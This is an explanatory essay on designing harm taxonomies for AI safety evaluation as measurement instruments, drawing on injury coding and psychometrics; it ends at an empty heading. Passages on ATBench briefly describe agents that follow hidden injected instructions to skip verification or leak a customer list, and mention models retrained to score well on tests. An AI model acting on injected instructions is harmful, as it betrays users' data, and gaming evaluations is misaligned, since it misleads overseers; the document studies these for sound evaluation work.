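# Building harm taxonomies for AI model evaluation that work as measurement instruments

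## What a harm taxonomy is for, and what makes it a measuring instrument

A harm taxonomy is a defined set of categories for sorting material by the harm, or source of harm, it involves. In AI evaluation, the material may be test prompts, a model's responses to them, or reports of real-world incidents. Typical categories are violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate. Some taxonomies have a dozen categories, and others have more than sixty.

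Evaluators use a harm taxonomy at several stages. Before the test, they use it to decide how many prompts each category gets. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 12 categories 1,000 prompts. After the model has answered, a rater (a person or another language model) judges whether each response breaks the rules for its category, and the evaluator reports the percentage of responses in each category that do. After release, somebody counts incidents under the same headings or similar ones. People use the results to decide whether to release the system, which weakness to fix first, and whether the new version is safer than the old one.

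### A running example

In this invented example, an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot and collects one response to each. Each prompt with its scored response is one item, the basic unit of a test. Raters put every response into one of five categories by subject and mark it as violating or not. For example, they put a refusal to help with a burglary under nonviolent crime and mark it as not violating.

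| Category | Responses | Violating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Nonviolent crime | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Self-harm | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Hate | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Other | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

"Other" is a residual category for cases that fit nowhere else. Given these numbers, a product team would probably start with the nonviolent crime category, and a manager who had promised to release any model below 8% overall would release this one.

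### Harm, hazard and risk

Evaluators need to distinguish harm, hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. Harm is damage that occurs, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, separates actual from potential damage. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (European Commission, *Article 3*), which gives that definition legal force in the EU.

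By these definitions, most harm taxonomies for model evaluation are lists of hazards. When a chatbot being tested explains how to hurt someone, its answer is hazardous, but nobody has been harmed. Ghosh and colleagues state that their categories apply to hazardous content in responses, and that they did not develop them to assess the risk of actual harm. The 10% in the table is the rate of hazardous responses to 300 particular prompts. To estimate risk from that rate, one would have to know how often real users ask such questions, how often they act on the answers, and how bad the results are.

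A harm's category gives little indication of its severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use software tools, treats the two as independent dimensions. For example, a privacy harm can be a draft that the user can still delete or an irreversible disclosure to outsiders. A 10% rate for nonviolent crime might well be less worrying than a 4% rate for violent crime.

Incident counts also depend on how "incident" is defined. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the term for events that did or could have caused harm, while Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Two registers could receive identical reports and publish different incident totals if they used different definitions.

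### Lists that organise and lists that count

Some taxonomies exist mainly to help people think. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) presents HARM66+, which arranges 66 types of harm in three tiers. Its developers mapped the harms from more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents onto it and also tried it on the harms in 16 works of science fiction. A list that broad helps people notice harms they have overlooked, but it does not guarantee dependable counts. The developers checked that each category captures an ethical dimension that the others cannot absorb. This tests the concepts, but two raters could accept that all 66 types are distinct in principle and still file the same incident under different ones.

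*Safety Nudges* (2026) uses a short list of fourteen categories of concern, plus "other", chosen so that a language model could audit them from a single chat transcript. The paper describes the list as not intended to cover every harm. Such a list excludes, by design, harms that become visible only over months or across many users.

The AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, falls in between. It sets out the elements of an AI harm, separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and lets users define further categories. Before applying it to data, users have to specify the elements closely enough to extract the information they need from their source. This step starts to turn a list into an instrument. Raters need a codebook, meaning written definitions, examples and decision rules, and they need to know what material they are coding and what counts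 as one case. In the running example, the codebook has to settle whether a slur quoted in a history lesson counts as "hate".

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in a reference work on testing, describes reliability as the consistency of scores "over replications of a measurement procedure". Evaluators have to decide what counts as a replication. It could be a second rater reading the same responses, a fresh draw of prompts, or the same prompts sent again the next day. A chatbot's score may be consistent across some of these but not others.

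Validity is how far the evidence supports an interpretation of a result. The construct is the attribute a score should measure, here the chatbot's tendency to give responses that break the rules. *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (American Educational Research Association et al., 2014) attaches validity to an interpretation for a particular use and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". So the question "is our hate category valid?" is incomplete because it specifies neither an interpretation nor a use. The category may be good enough for ranking two chatbots on the same prompts, but without more evidence it is almost certainly not good enough for estimating how much hateful text users will see next year.

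An instrument can be reliable without being valid. If an exam has a mistake in its answer key, every marker who follows the key will give the same wrong marks. The *Standards* treat this as a loss of validity but not of reliability. A classification rule can have the same effect, as in the case of American hospitals.

CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) contain the rules US hospital coders use to turn medical records into codes. If the intent behind an injury is unknown or unspecified, coders must record it as accidental. They may choose "undetermined" only when the record specifies that nobody can determine the intent. If a man's chart records only that he was walking down the street, heard shots and found that he was wounded, two coders who follow the rule will agree that the shooting was an accident, and both will probably be wrong.

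*Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (Miller, Azrael and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the records of 1,227 gunshot cases at three US trauma centres. The researchers judged 837 of them to be assaults, but hospital coders had recorded 234 of those (28%) as accidents. In total, the hospitals coded 432 shootings as accidents, while the researchers found 168. Anyone planning prevention from the hospital codes would have believed that accidents made up over a third of gunshot injuries, when the true share was nearer one in seven.

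The default rule cannot be the whole explanation. Even where the record explicitly described violence between people, coders entered 22% of the assaults as accidents. A milder version of the pattern also appeared under the previous edition of the codes, in which the default was "undetermined". The charts seem to have held enough information, since trauma registrars, whose job is to record how injuries came about, identified about 96% of the assaults. Miller and colleagues had no data on individual coders, so they could not measure how well coders agreed with each other. The claim that the rule is easy to apply consistently is an inference from its wording.

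*EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, a comparison of ambulance and emergency department records in North Carolina, attributes more of the error to the default. It concludes that the rule inflates the count of accidental shootings and lowers the counts of assaults and self-harm. It also warns that defaulting to assault instead could overcount assaults considerably. The guidelines in force since October 2026 still default to accident.

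AI codebooks also have defaults. Ghosh and colleagues tell raters to lean towards the benign reading when a response is truly ambiguous, and to flag cases they cannot decide. Such a default should raise agreement, but it may also keep the measured violation rate below its true level, which no agreement statistic would reveal.

Neither kind of check is standard practice in AI evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, covering safety and many other topics. Of these, 53.4% presented evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review gives "harmlessness" as an example of a phenomenon with a contested definition.

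### Four questions, and the decisions that depend on them

Assessing a harm taxonomy means asking whether raters agree, whether the categories are distinct, what is left out, and whether results stay comparable over time. A taxonomy can do well on three of these and fail on the fourth, and each kind of failure undermines a different decision.

When raters disagree about which category a response belongs in, the team can end up fixing the wrong problem first. Suppose that in ten of the violating responses in the running example, the chatbot helped a user write a threat. One rater files threats under nonviolent crime, as Ghosh and colleagues do. Another files them under violent crime because of the violence they threaten. Moving those ten responses from nonviolent to violent crime raises the violent crime rate from 4% to 7.7% (20 of 260) and lowers the nonviolent crime rate from 10% to 6.9%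 (20 of 290). Violent crime is now the worst category in the table, although the chatbot's responses haven't changed. Evaluators usually check for such disagreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Disagreement may also be uneven across prompts. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people rate the harmfulness of prompts, annotators diverged most over prompts of intermediate to high harm, so average agreement can be high across many easy cases even when raters still disagree on the difficult ones.

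Overlap between categories leads people to count one weakness or one safeguard as two. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a response that endorses violent crime against a certain race, which belongs under both hate and violent crime. If raters must choose one, the hate rate partly reflects how they happened to choose. Categories can also overlap statistically. If the rates for hate and violent crime always rose and fell together across twenty chatbots, a buyer who required good scores on both would get roughly one assurance rather than the two they expected. Methods such as item response theory, which estimates the abilities of test-takers and the properties of items together, can help detect this.

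A coverage gap is a harm within the stated scope that no category or no item captures, and it undermines the decision to release. If the evaluator meant to cover privacy but none of the 1,000 prompts asks for a private person's home address, a chatbot that hands out addresses freely can still score 7%, and the table will show no sign of the problem. The seven violating responses under "other" may also point to a gap, because a reader of the table cannot tell whether they are seven unrelated oddities or seven cases of one harm that deserves its own row. Some omissions are deliberate and declared, but a manager who reads only the grade may not know about them. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, leave out bias, environmental impact, inaccurate medical advice and expert attackers.

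Comparisons over time fail when changes in the models, the raters or the definitions alter what a score means. Suppose the evaluator revises the codebook so that crimes described in fiction no longer count as violations, then tests the chatbot's next version and gets 5%. If 20 of the original 70 violations were in stories, the old version would also have scored 5% under the new rule. The team would credit its latest safety training with an improvement that came from the codebook revision, and might well stop looking for training that reduces violations.

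### Why look to injury epidemiology and psychometrics

Both fields faced these questions long before anyone tested a chatbot. Injury epidemiology studies how injuries happen and to whom, and it depends on coders to turn untidy narratives into countable categories. The CDC has codes for an injury's cause, intent and place, and for the patient's activity and status. It says the codes are for injury research and for evaluating prevention. AI evaluators want to use responses and incident reports in a similar way.

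The comparison is weaker in one respect, because injury codes classify events that happen whether or not anyone codes them. A gunshot patient arrives at the hospital even if no suitable code exists, and a researcher who doubts a code can go back to the chart, as Miller and colleagues did. In a model evaluation, the evaluator creates the events by writing the prompts. The running example has 300 responses about nonviolent crime because the evaluator chose that number, so it doesn't show how often users bring up the subject. Databases of real AI incidents are closer to the injury case.

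Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, helps with the other half of the problem, which is how to infer something unobservable from a sample of answers. But its tests measure people, who can cram for a test but can't be adjusted until their wrong answers disappear. A developer can do something like this to a model by retraining it against the test. The score then improves on the tested prompts, while the tendency it was meant to measure may hardly have changed. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues keep their official prompts confidential and hold others in reserve, to rotate in and to check for signs of overfitting.

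## How injury epidemiology, psychometrics and AI safety each make a classification

In all three fields, someone drafts a list of categories or test questions. The fields differ mostly in how much testing happens before people rely on the draft and who has the authority to change it afterwards.

### Injury codes and their critics

The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and its member states adopt each new edition. Hospitals use one set of ICD codes for the damage to the body, such as a broken wrist, and another for the external cause, such as a fall from a ladder. Countries can add detail in national versions. In the American version, ICD-10-CM, the default for unexplained shootings is "accident".

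Critics have objected since 1980 to a lack of logic and flexibility in the external cause codes for injuries, according to Ahmadian, Salehi and Padidar (2021), in *International classification of external causes of injury*. Langley (1982), in *The International Classification of Diseases codes for describing injuries*, listed shortcomings and suggested improvements. For example, a single ICD-10 code combines the intent behind an injury with its mechanism. Accidental shootings and gun assaults therefore have codes in different parts of the ICD-10 chapter, and a researcher who wants all gunshot injuries has to combine several groups of codes.

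Researchers working under WHO responded with the International Classification of External Causes of Injury (ICECI), which records each feature of the event separately. Its core module has seven axes: intent, mechanism, the object or substance involved, place, activity, alcohol use and other drug use. Other modules add detail on violence, transport, place, sport and work.

WHO's *International Classification of External Causes of Injury (ICECI)* dates its consultation draft to May 1998. A WHO working group tested a draft during 1999, partly on 100 case scenarios (Steenkamp and Harrison 2000, in *ICECI*). The CDC also piloted a short version on emergency department records to see how well it captured details such as mechanism, intent and place. In October 2002, after what the European Commission counts as two decades of debate, the network that oversees WHO's classifications accepted ICECI,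 but only as an alpha version for testing. de Kleijn – de Vrankrijker and Mulder (2018) note that it did not replace the ICD-10 chapters on injuries and their causes. Its last electronic version came out in July 2004.

The ICD itself changed more slowly. A presentation by the Research Centre for Injury Studies in Adelaide describes the changes from the ninth edition to the tenth as fairly minor and the proposals for the eleventh as more far-reaching. Much of the advice on the eleventh came from a specialist group led by Kirsten McKenzie and Lois Fingerhut. WHO released ICD-11 in 2018, and member states adopted it in 2019. It took effect in January 2022, forty years after Langley's critique.

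All this deliberation did not produce thorough evidence. When Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024) set out to review studies of the ICD-10 injury codes in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, they noted that nobody had yet systematically reviewed the codes' overall validity and reliability. Health services had by then used the codes for planning for about thirty years.

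### The ICD-11 pilot in China

China's National Health Commission started a national pilot of ICD-11 in December 2021. Member states had already adopted the new edition, so the pilot could influence training, software and later updates, but not the original choice of categories. The pilot covered all the diagnoses that hospitals code at discharge, and external causes are a small part of these.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, describe a trial of ICD-11 for which provincial authorities nominated 59 leading hospitals. The organisers supplied coding software, gave 853 people two days of online training and set them an exam. Then 563 coders used ICD-11 on real discharges for two months. Of the 59 hospitals, 56 reached live coding, and together they coded about 3.7 million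 diagnoses for 873,425 patients.

The accuracy figures come from the exam, which included 25 short cases. The researchers drew one coder at random from each of 58 hospitals so that colleagues with the same habits would not distort the result. ICD-11 often requires a main code, called the stem code, plus further codes for the cause or other details, so the researchers scored both the stem code alone and the complete answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters.

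| Exam cases | Complete answer correct | Main code correct | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 82.9% | 92.2% | 0.792 |
| 7 that needed one code | 91.4% | 93.7% | 0.852 |
| 18 that needed a combination | 79.1% | 91.6% | 0.761 |

Most answers were completely correct. In just over half of the wrong ones, the coder chose the right main code but omitted some of the detail or got it wrong. Accuracy on individual cases ranged from 15.5% to 100%. In one case, a patient lost hearing after a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. Coders had to record the harm, its cause and how the cause produced it, which is close to what an injury researcher would ask of them. On this case, 51.7% of answers were correct.

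These results are better than those of earlier ICD-11 studies, two of which reported accuracy of 71.6% and 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in cases, training and software may explain the gap. Accuracy may well be lower in ordinary use, because the hospitals were among the best equipped in the country and exam cases are tidier than patients' charts. Coders at the hospital that had run the training also provided the answer key, so "accuracy" here partly means agreement with the trainers.

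The pilot fed into the revision of ICD-11 through an online platform where users can propose changes. The Chinese team submitted proposals there for concepts that the classification lacked. The team also set up a national platform to screen suggestions in Chinese before translating the good ones for WHO.

### Psychological tests and the DSM-5

The publisher of a psychological test decides when to release it, and no international assembly adopts it. The main constraint is a duty to document the test. The *Standards* of the American educational and psychological associations set out what a developer should be able to show.

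Test developers start by writing down the construct the test should measure, whom it will test, and how people will use the scores. They then turn this into a specification of content and format. If the evaluator in the running example built the self-harm category this way, the construct might be the chatbot's tendency to withhold encouragement and instructions from a user who asks about hurting themselves. The specification would set how many prompts should concern suicide, cutting or disordered eating, and how many should disguise the request.

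Item writers then produce more items than the test needs, because later stages will eliminate some of them. Experts review the draft for content validity, which means checking that the items represent all the important parts of the construct. One common statistic is the content validity ratio. If *n* of *N* experts call an item essential, the ratio is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when no expert thinks the item essential, through 0, when half do, to 1, when all do. With five experts, a single dissenter lowers it from 1 to 0.6, so one person's opinion can change a small panel's result considerably. Even small projects can do this step. Before interviewing injured patients in an Iranian hospital, Ahmadian and colleagues had five specialists assess their questionnaire using this ratio and a related index, then gave it twice to 15 patients to check whether the answers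 were consistent.

A small pilot comes next, mainly to catch confusing wording, followed by item analysis. The two basic statistics are difficulty, the share of test-takers who pass the item, and discrimination, usually the correlation between passing it and scoring well on the rest of the test. If an evaluator tries the self-harm prompts on twenty chatbots and all twenty refuse one, that prompt cannot help rank them, though the evaluator might keep it as a minimum requirement. If the chatbots that are safest on the other prompts tend to "fail" a prompt while the worst ones pass, something is probably wrong with the prompt. It may be a reasonable question about coping with self-harm, which a good chatbot should answer and a clumsy one refuses.

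In the field trial, developers give the surviving items to a larger sample, which the *Standards* say should resemble the intended test-takers as closely as possible. They use the results to estimate reliability and finalize the scoring. After release, the publisher must watch for new research or changes in the subject that undermine the interpretation of scores, and revise or withdraw the test if necessary, though age alone is not a reason to revise it.

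A harm taxonomy sorts cases into categories, so it is closer to the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, than to most psychological tests, which produce a score. Specialist work groups drafted the criteria for each disorder, the association posted drafts online for comment, and its trustees approved the final text.

Before approval, the association ran field trials at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, at most two weeks apart, and the second did not know the first's diagnosis. The organisers chose patients so that the disorders under study would occur often enough to analyse. They gave clinicians only about as much training as any practitioner could expect after publication, to avoid testing the manual on unusually well-prepared users.

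Separate interviews are a harder test of agreement than having two clinicians watch one recording, because patients may describe themselves differently the second time and clinicians may ask different questions. Having two raters read the same AI response is like having two clinicians watch one recording. To match separate interviews, an evaluator would also have to send the prompt again and rate the new response.

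### Four routes to an AI taxonomy

AI projects have no common procedure. Some convene a committee, some extract categories from laws or earlier lists, and some start from incidents.

MLCommons, the nonprofit that runs AILuminate, developed it through a working group that anyone could join, although most participants were researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues report that the group chose the hazards by consensus and drew on feedback from a preliminary release, version 0.5. MLCommons then hired outside suppliers to write the prompts. It invited six of more than 25 candidates to submit full proposals, had six members score the proposals on five criteria, and chose three suppliers after interviews. The suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts in all, half for official tests and half for practice.

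The prompts themselves were checked less thoroughly. MLCommons assessed their variety, realism and coverage of the hazards, and fifteen volunteers spot-checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism across four languages, at most 750 prompts in total. These checks concerned how the prompts read, not how they perform, which item analysis would have shown.

Each AILuminate prompt comes with a hazard category, and raters decide only whether the response is unacceptable under any category. This spares them many borderline decisions, but it also means that their ratings cannot measure whether two people would put the same response in the same category.

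*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) takes its categories from eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read the policies line by line and merged provisions that meant the same thing in different words. OpenAI's ban on tailored legal, medical or financial advice without professional review, for example, overlaps with Google's ban on unlicensed professional practice. This produced 314 specific categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. They avoided using language models throughout because they feared the models would invent content.

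This method lets anyone trace a category to a provision that a government or company wrote. But the total of 314 depends heavily on how the developers chose to count. For privacy and discrimination, they paired every type of activity with every type of protected data or characteristic, which produced 132 of the 314 categories, or 42%. In the method section, they don't report checking whether a second team reading the same 24 documents would extract the same list. They say they intend to update the taxonomy as policies change.

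A related team turned the list into a test, *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Language models drafted prompts for each of the 314 categories, and human experts typically edited each prompt two or three times. The team then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appeal to authority. The test has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category, so one changed verdict moves a category's refusal rate by more than five percentage points.

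The MIT AI Risk Repository combines earlier frameworks (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*). The team searched the literature under a preregistered protocol, and by the March 2026 version had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To build the domain taxonomy, they tried to code the collected risks with an existing list of language model risks and changed the list wherever risks did not fit. The original list had six areas and no good place for failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems or weak governance. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

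Slattery and colleagues had two screeners compare their decisions on a trial batch of 23 records when choosing what to read, and the screeners agreed on 21. But only one reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant. The authors acknowledge that they have not tested whether outside users can apply the categories reliably, and they recommend that somebody do so. Their maintenance plan is the clearest among the four projects: two review cycles a year, a public form for suggestions, a dated log of changes, and a promise to say so on the website if updates stop.

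Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that CSET's framework grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about injuries or financial loss. In one incident, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

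When CSET adapted the framework to the database, it stopped separating actual from potential intangible harm because the line was hard to draw and the reports often lacked the necessary detail. Hoffmann and Frase advise other users to follow the same process, which is to study the data, define and document the categories, apply them to representative incidents, refine the definitions and repeat.

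In the version now attached to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classify every incident independently. Colleagues then review the annotations and check a random selection before publication, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. Of the four projects, this procedure comes closest to how the older fields test a category. An agreement statistic could be calculated from the two sets of annotations, but the page does not give one.

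### The review of 445 benchmarks

Four projects are too few to show what is typical. Bean and colleagues studied a larger sample, though of benchmarks rather than taxonomies. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences and used keyword filtering, automated screening and manual review to select 445 benchmarks, which 29 experts then assessed.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. A developer can use a contested definition as long as they state it. But two benchmarks can both report "harmlessness" while measuring different things, and a buyer who compares the scores without noticing this can be misled.

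Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is more worrying for anyone making release decisions. In the running example, if the prompts are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, the overall rate of 7% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The manager who promised to release any model below 8% therefore cannot be confident that this one qualifies.

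The review covers few alignment benchmarks (8.1% of its sample) and no papers from after 2024. Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer assess 46 of the papers and, to their credit, published the unflattering result. Agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524, which is moderate, so the review's percentages are approximate.

### Which steps AI projects skip, and whether they should

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the four projects and the benchmark review.

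| Step | Injury codes | Psychological tests and DSM-5 | AI harm taxonomies | Usually skipped in AI? Best case for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define what to measure | Decades of published criticism | Written construct and specification | Usually defined, often in contested terms | No |
| Draft categories or items | WHO working groups and advisers | Item writers or specialist work groups | Committees, policy texts, earlier lists, incidents | No |
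| Expert review | Consultation drafts, advisory groups | Experts rate items; public comment on DSM-5 | Varies from open committees to internal review | Partly. Outside review takes time |
| Trial before release | Scenarios and emergency records for ICECI | Pilot and field trial | About 100 incidents at CSET; preliminary release of AILuminate | Often. Hazards may change before the trial ends |
| Measure agreement on categories | 58 coders in the ICD-11 pilot, after adoption | Two separate interviews per DSM-5 patient | Double annotation at CSET; one coder per risk at MIT | Yes. Double coding costs twice as much |
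| Analyse items | Does not apply | Difficulty and discrimination | Checks on realism and variety | Yes. New prompts soon replace old ones |
| Maintain and revise | Proposals to WHO, new editions | Publisher revises or withdraws | Twice a year at MIT; an intention at AIR 2024 | Partly. Funding is short-term |

The best argument for skipping steps is that it saves time. ICECI took six years to go from its consultation draft to its last version, and an AI evaluator on that schedule would publish categories for systems no longer in use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a taxonomy based on technical methods and designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under its "other" category.

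AIR 2024 had a similar problem within months. Four of its categories, covering matters such as workers' rights and job quality, came only from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A two-year field trial of those categories would have outlasted the order.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any one taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database. If a project lacks the resources to code every case once, expecting it to code every case twice is unrealistic.

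These are good arguments against a long field trial but weak ones against measuring agreement on a sample. Coders in the Iranian study needed three minutes on average to record all the external causes of an injury. At that pace, two raters could each code 100 cases in five hours, which is little enough work for a project to repeat whenever it revises its categories.

Item analysis may take even less work, because the test-takers are models. Zeng and colleagues ran 22 models on their benchmark, so they already have the responses needed for a first look at which prompts every model refuses and which give odd results. Twenty-two models is a small sample for these statistics, and models from the same developer may behave alike, but a rough analysis would be enough to identify the worst items.

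How much a project can safely skip also depends on how people use the results. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and coding by one person is probably good enough for that. They also report that the frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, an order that a second coder might well reverse.

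## Choosing the structure and writing the coding rules

The developers of a harm taxonomy must first decide what raters will sort. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for help with a burglary. The request is a prompt, the agent's explanation of how to force a window is a response, its online order for a crowbar is an action, and the burglary, if it happens, is an event. All four could go under "nonviolent crime", but a total that counts them together is hard to interpret.

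### What raters classify

Each AILuminate prompt has a hazard category, but raters do not specify which category a response violates. Ghosh and colleagues score each category as the percentage of responses to its prompts that are unacceptable. The defamation score therefore includes unacceptable responses of any kind to defamation prompts, and it may differ from the percentage of responses that defame somebody.

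Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes a response is hazardous in the same way as its prompt. They note that a defamation prompt could lead to a response that contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. Suppose 1,000 defamation prompts draw 30 unacceptable responses, of which 12 contain no defamation but explain how to intimidate the prompt's target. The defamation score is 3%, although only 1.8% of the responses are defamatory. If the privacy prompts draw five defamatory responses, those count towards the privacy score.

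Classifying prompts still has a practical advantage. The evaluator fixes the categories before any model answers, so every chatbot faces the same 1,000 defamation prompts. When raters classify responses by subject, as in the running example, the number of responses in each category depends on how often the chatbot changes the subject. The score by prompt is a good measure of how a chatbot handles people who want defamatory text, but to learn how much defamation it produces, raters have to classify the responses too. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a possible improvement. It might take little extra work, because the models they considered as automatic raters can already identify the type of violation.

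Evaluating agents requires a larger unit of coding than a single response. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 simulated agent trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a task: the user's requests, the agent's replies, its calls to software tools and what the tools returned. In one of them, hidden instructions lead the agent to skip a verification step and post an unverified summary on Discord, a chat platform. A rater who saw only the final post might find nothing wrong. In other trajectories, the agent obtains a permission early that becomes dangerous only several turns later.

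In ATBench, raters give each trajectory a single verdict, safe or unsafe, and do not label individual steps. This suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to test whether safety monitors can recognise and diagnose an unsafe trajectory. A developer who wants to know at which step the agent should have stopped would need labels for each step.

A codebook for real events also needs a rule for what counts as one event. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover a single instance of harm, while others bundle related instances because a journalist wrote about them together. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Injury researchers handle such questions by setting a rule. Miller and colleagues counted a patient's second shooting as a new case but ignored follow-up visits.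 *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, a North Carolina study, counted a patient twice if one ambulance took them to a hospital and another transferred them to a second. Either rule is workable, but comparing totals between the studies requires adjusting for the difference.

### One list or several axes

Developers can put all their categories in one list or ask raters separate questions about each case. Each question, with its own list of answers, is an axis. ATBench and the injury classification ICECI both use axes. The table applies five of ICECI's seven core axes to a driver hurt in a crash. It applies ATBench's three axes to an agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions and emails a customer list to a stranger.

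| Scheme | Axis | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICECI | Intent | Did somebody mean to cause the injury? | No |
| ICECI | Mechanism | How did the injury happen? | Car crash |
| ICECI | Object | What was involved? | Car |
| ICECI | Place | Where? | Public road |
| ICECI | Activity | What was the patient doing? | Driving |
| ATBench | Risk source | Where did the danger come from? | Indirect prompt injection |
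| ATBench | Failure mode | What did the agent do wrong? | Unauthorised disclosure of information |
| ATBench | Real-world harm | What was the consequence? | Harm to privacy and confidentiality |

Axes can describe many cases with few categories. ATBench has 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, so raters learn 32 definitions and can record 1,120 combinations. Analysts can also count cases on one axis alone, such as all privacy harms regardless of source. ICD-10's combined codes make this harder for gunshot injuries.

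ICECI's axes describe the circumstances of an injury side by side, while ATBench's follow a causal chain from the source of the danger through the agent's mistake to the damage. Li and colleagues chose this chain because single lists often mix concepts from different levels, which makes labels overlap. If "prompt injection", "disclosure of information" and "privacy harm" were all entries in one list, the emailed customer list would fit all three. Raters would have to choose between a cause, an action and a consequence, so better definitions would not help them.

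In the AI Incident Database, CSET's taxonomy records what harm occurred, and a separate taxonomy records why the system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the second taxonomy, which has separate lists for the system's goal (such as translation), the methods and technologies behind it (such as a transformer neural network) and the technical causes of the failure (such as distributional bias). If the two taxonomies were merged into one list, a hiring system that treated women unfairly because of skewed data could count under both "distributional bias" and "differential treatment". Sidhu and colleagues see no need to reconcile the taxonomies, since they record different things and a database can hold both.

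Separating cause from consequence is hard. Among the intangible harms that Hoffmann and Frase suggest for CSET's framework is "detrimental content", such as misinformation and hate speech, which is a source of harm. If a user of the framework also adds psychological harm, which they mention as an option, hate speech that distresses its target will belong in both categories. CSET's version for the database also has separate categories for differential treatment and violations of rights, although discrimination is sometimes a violation of rights. Hoffmann and Frase keep discrimination separate because they particularly want to study it. That choice is reasonable because they declare it, as long as nobody adds the two counts together.

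ATBench has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that discloses private information without authorisation will nearly always cause a privacy harm, so the label on one axis largely determines the label on the other. The axes cover different questions, but the answers need not vary independently, even though Li and colleagues call the axes orthogonal.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) analyzed 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers, and their analysis shows how much a classification by harm can depend on framing. (Their paper and Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks are both called *Measuring What Matters*.) Rismani and colleagues arranged their concepts in a chain from attributes to harms. An attribute is an observable property of a system, such as how it distributes loan approvals between groups. A criterion is the standard for judging the attribute, such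 as equal approval rates. When the attribute departs from what is expected, the system is in a hazardous state. Harm is what people then experience, such as being denied a loan they should have received.

The researchers sorted the measures into five types of harm. They found that the same hazards, such as unequal error rates between groups, appeared under three of them: representational harm (reinforcing a group's low standing), allocative harm (denying it resources) and quality-of-service harm (working less well for it). Because the hazard did not determine the type of harm, they classified each measure by the framing in the paper that proposed it. Their counts for these three types (104, 198 and 53, respectively) therefore partly reflect how authors chose to frame their work. They found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model, to a harm that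 users experienced.

This is another reason to classify test results by hazard and to use incident data for consequences, which transcripts rarely show. An axis is useful only if raters can find the answer in their material. Ahmadian and colleagues found all seven core ICECI axes in the hospital records of only one of 322 patients, and had to interview patients or relatives to fill the gaps. The technical causes of AI incidents are also hard to identify. Pittaras and McGregor let annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", and 51% of the labels on their first 41 incidents were "potential".

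### How fine the categories should be

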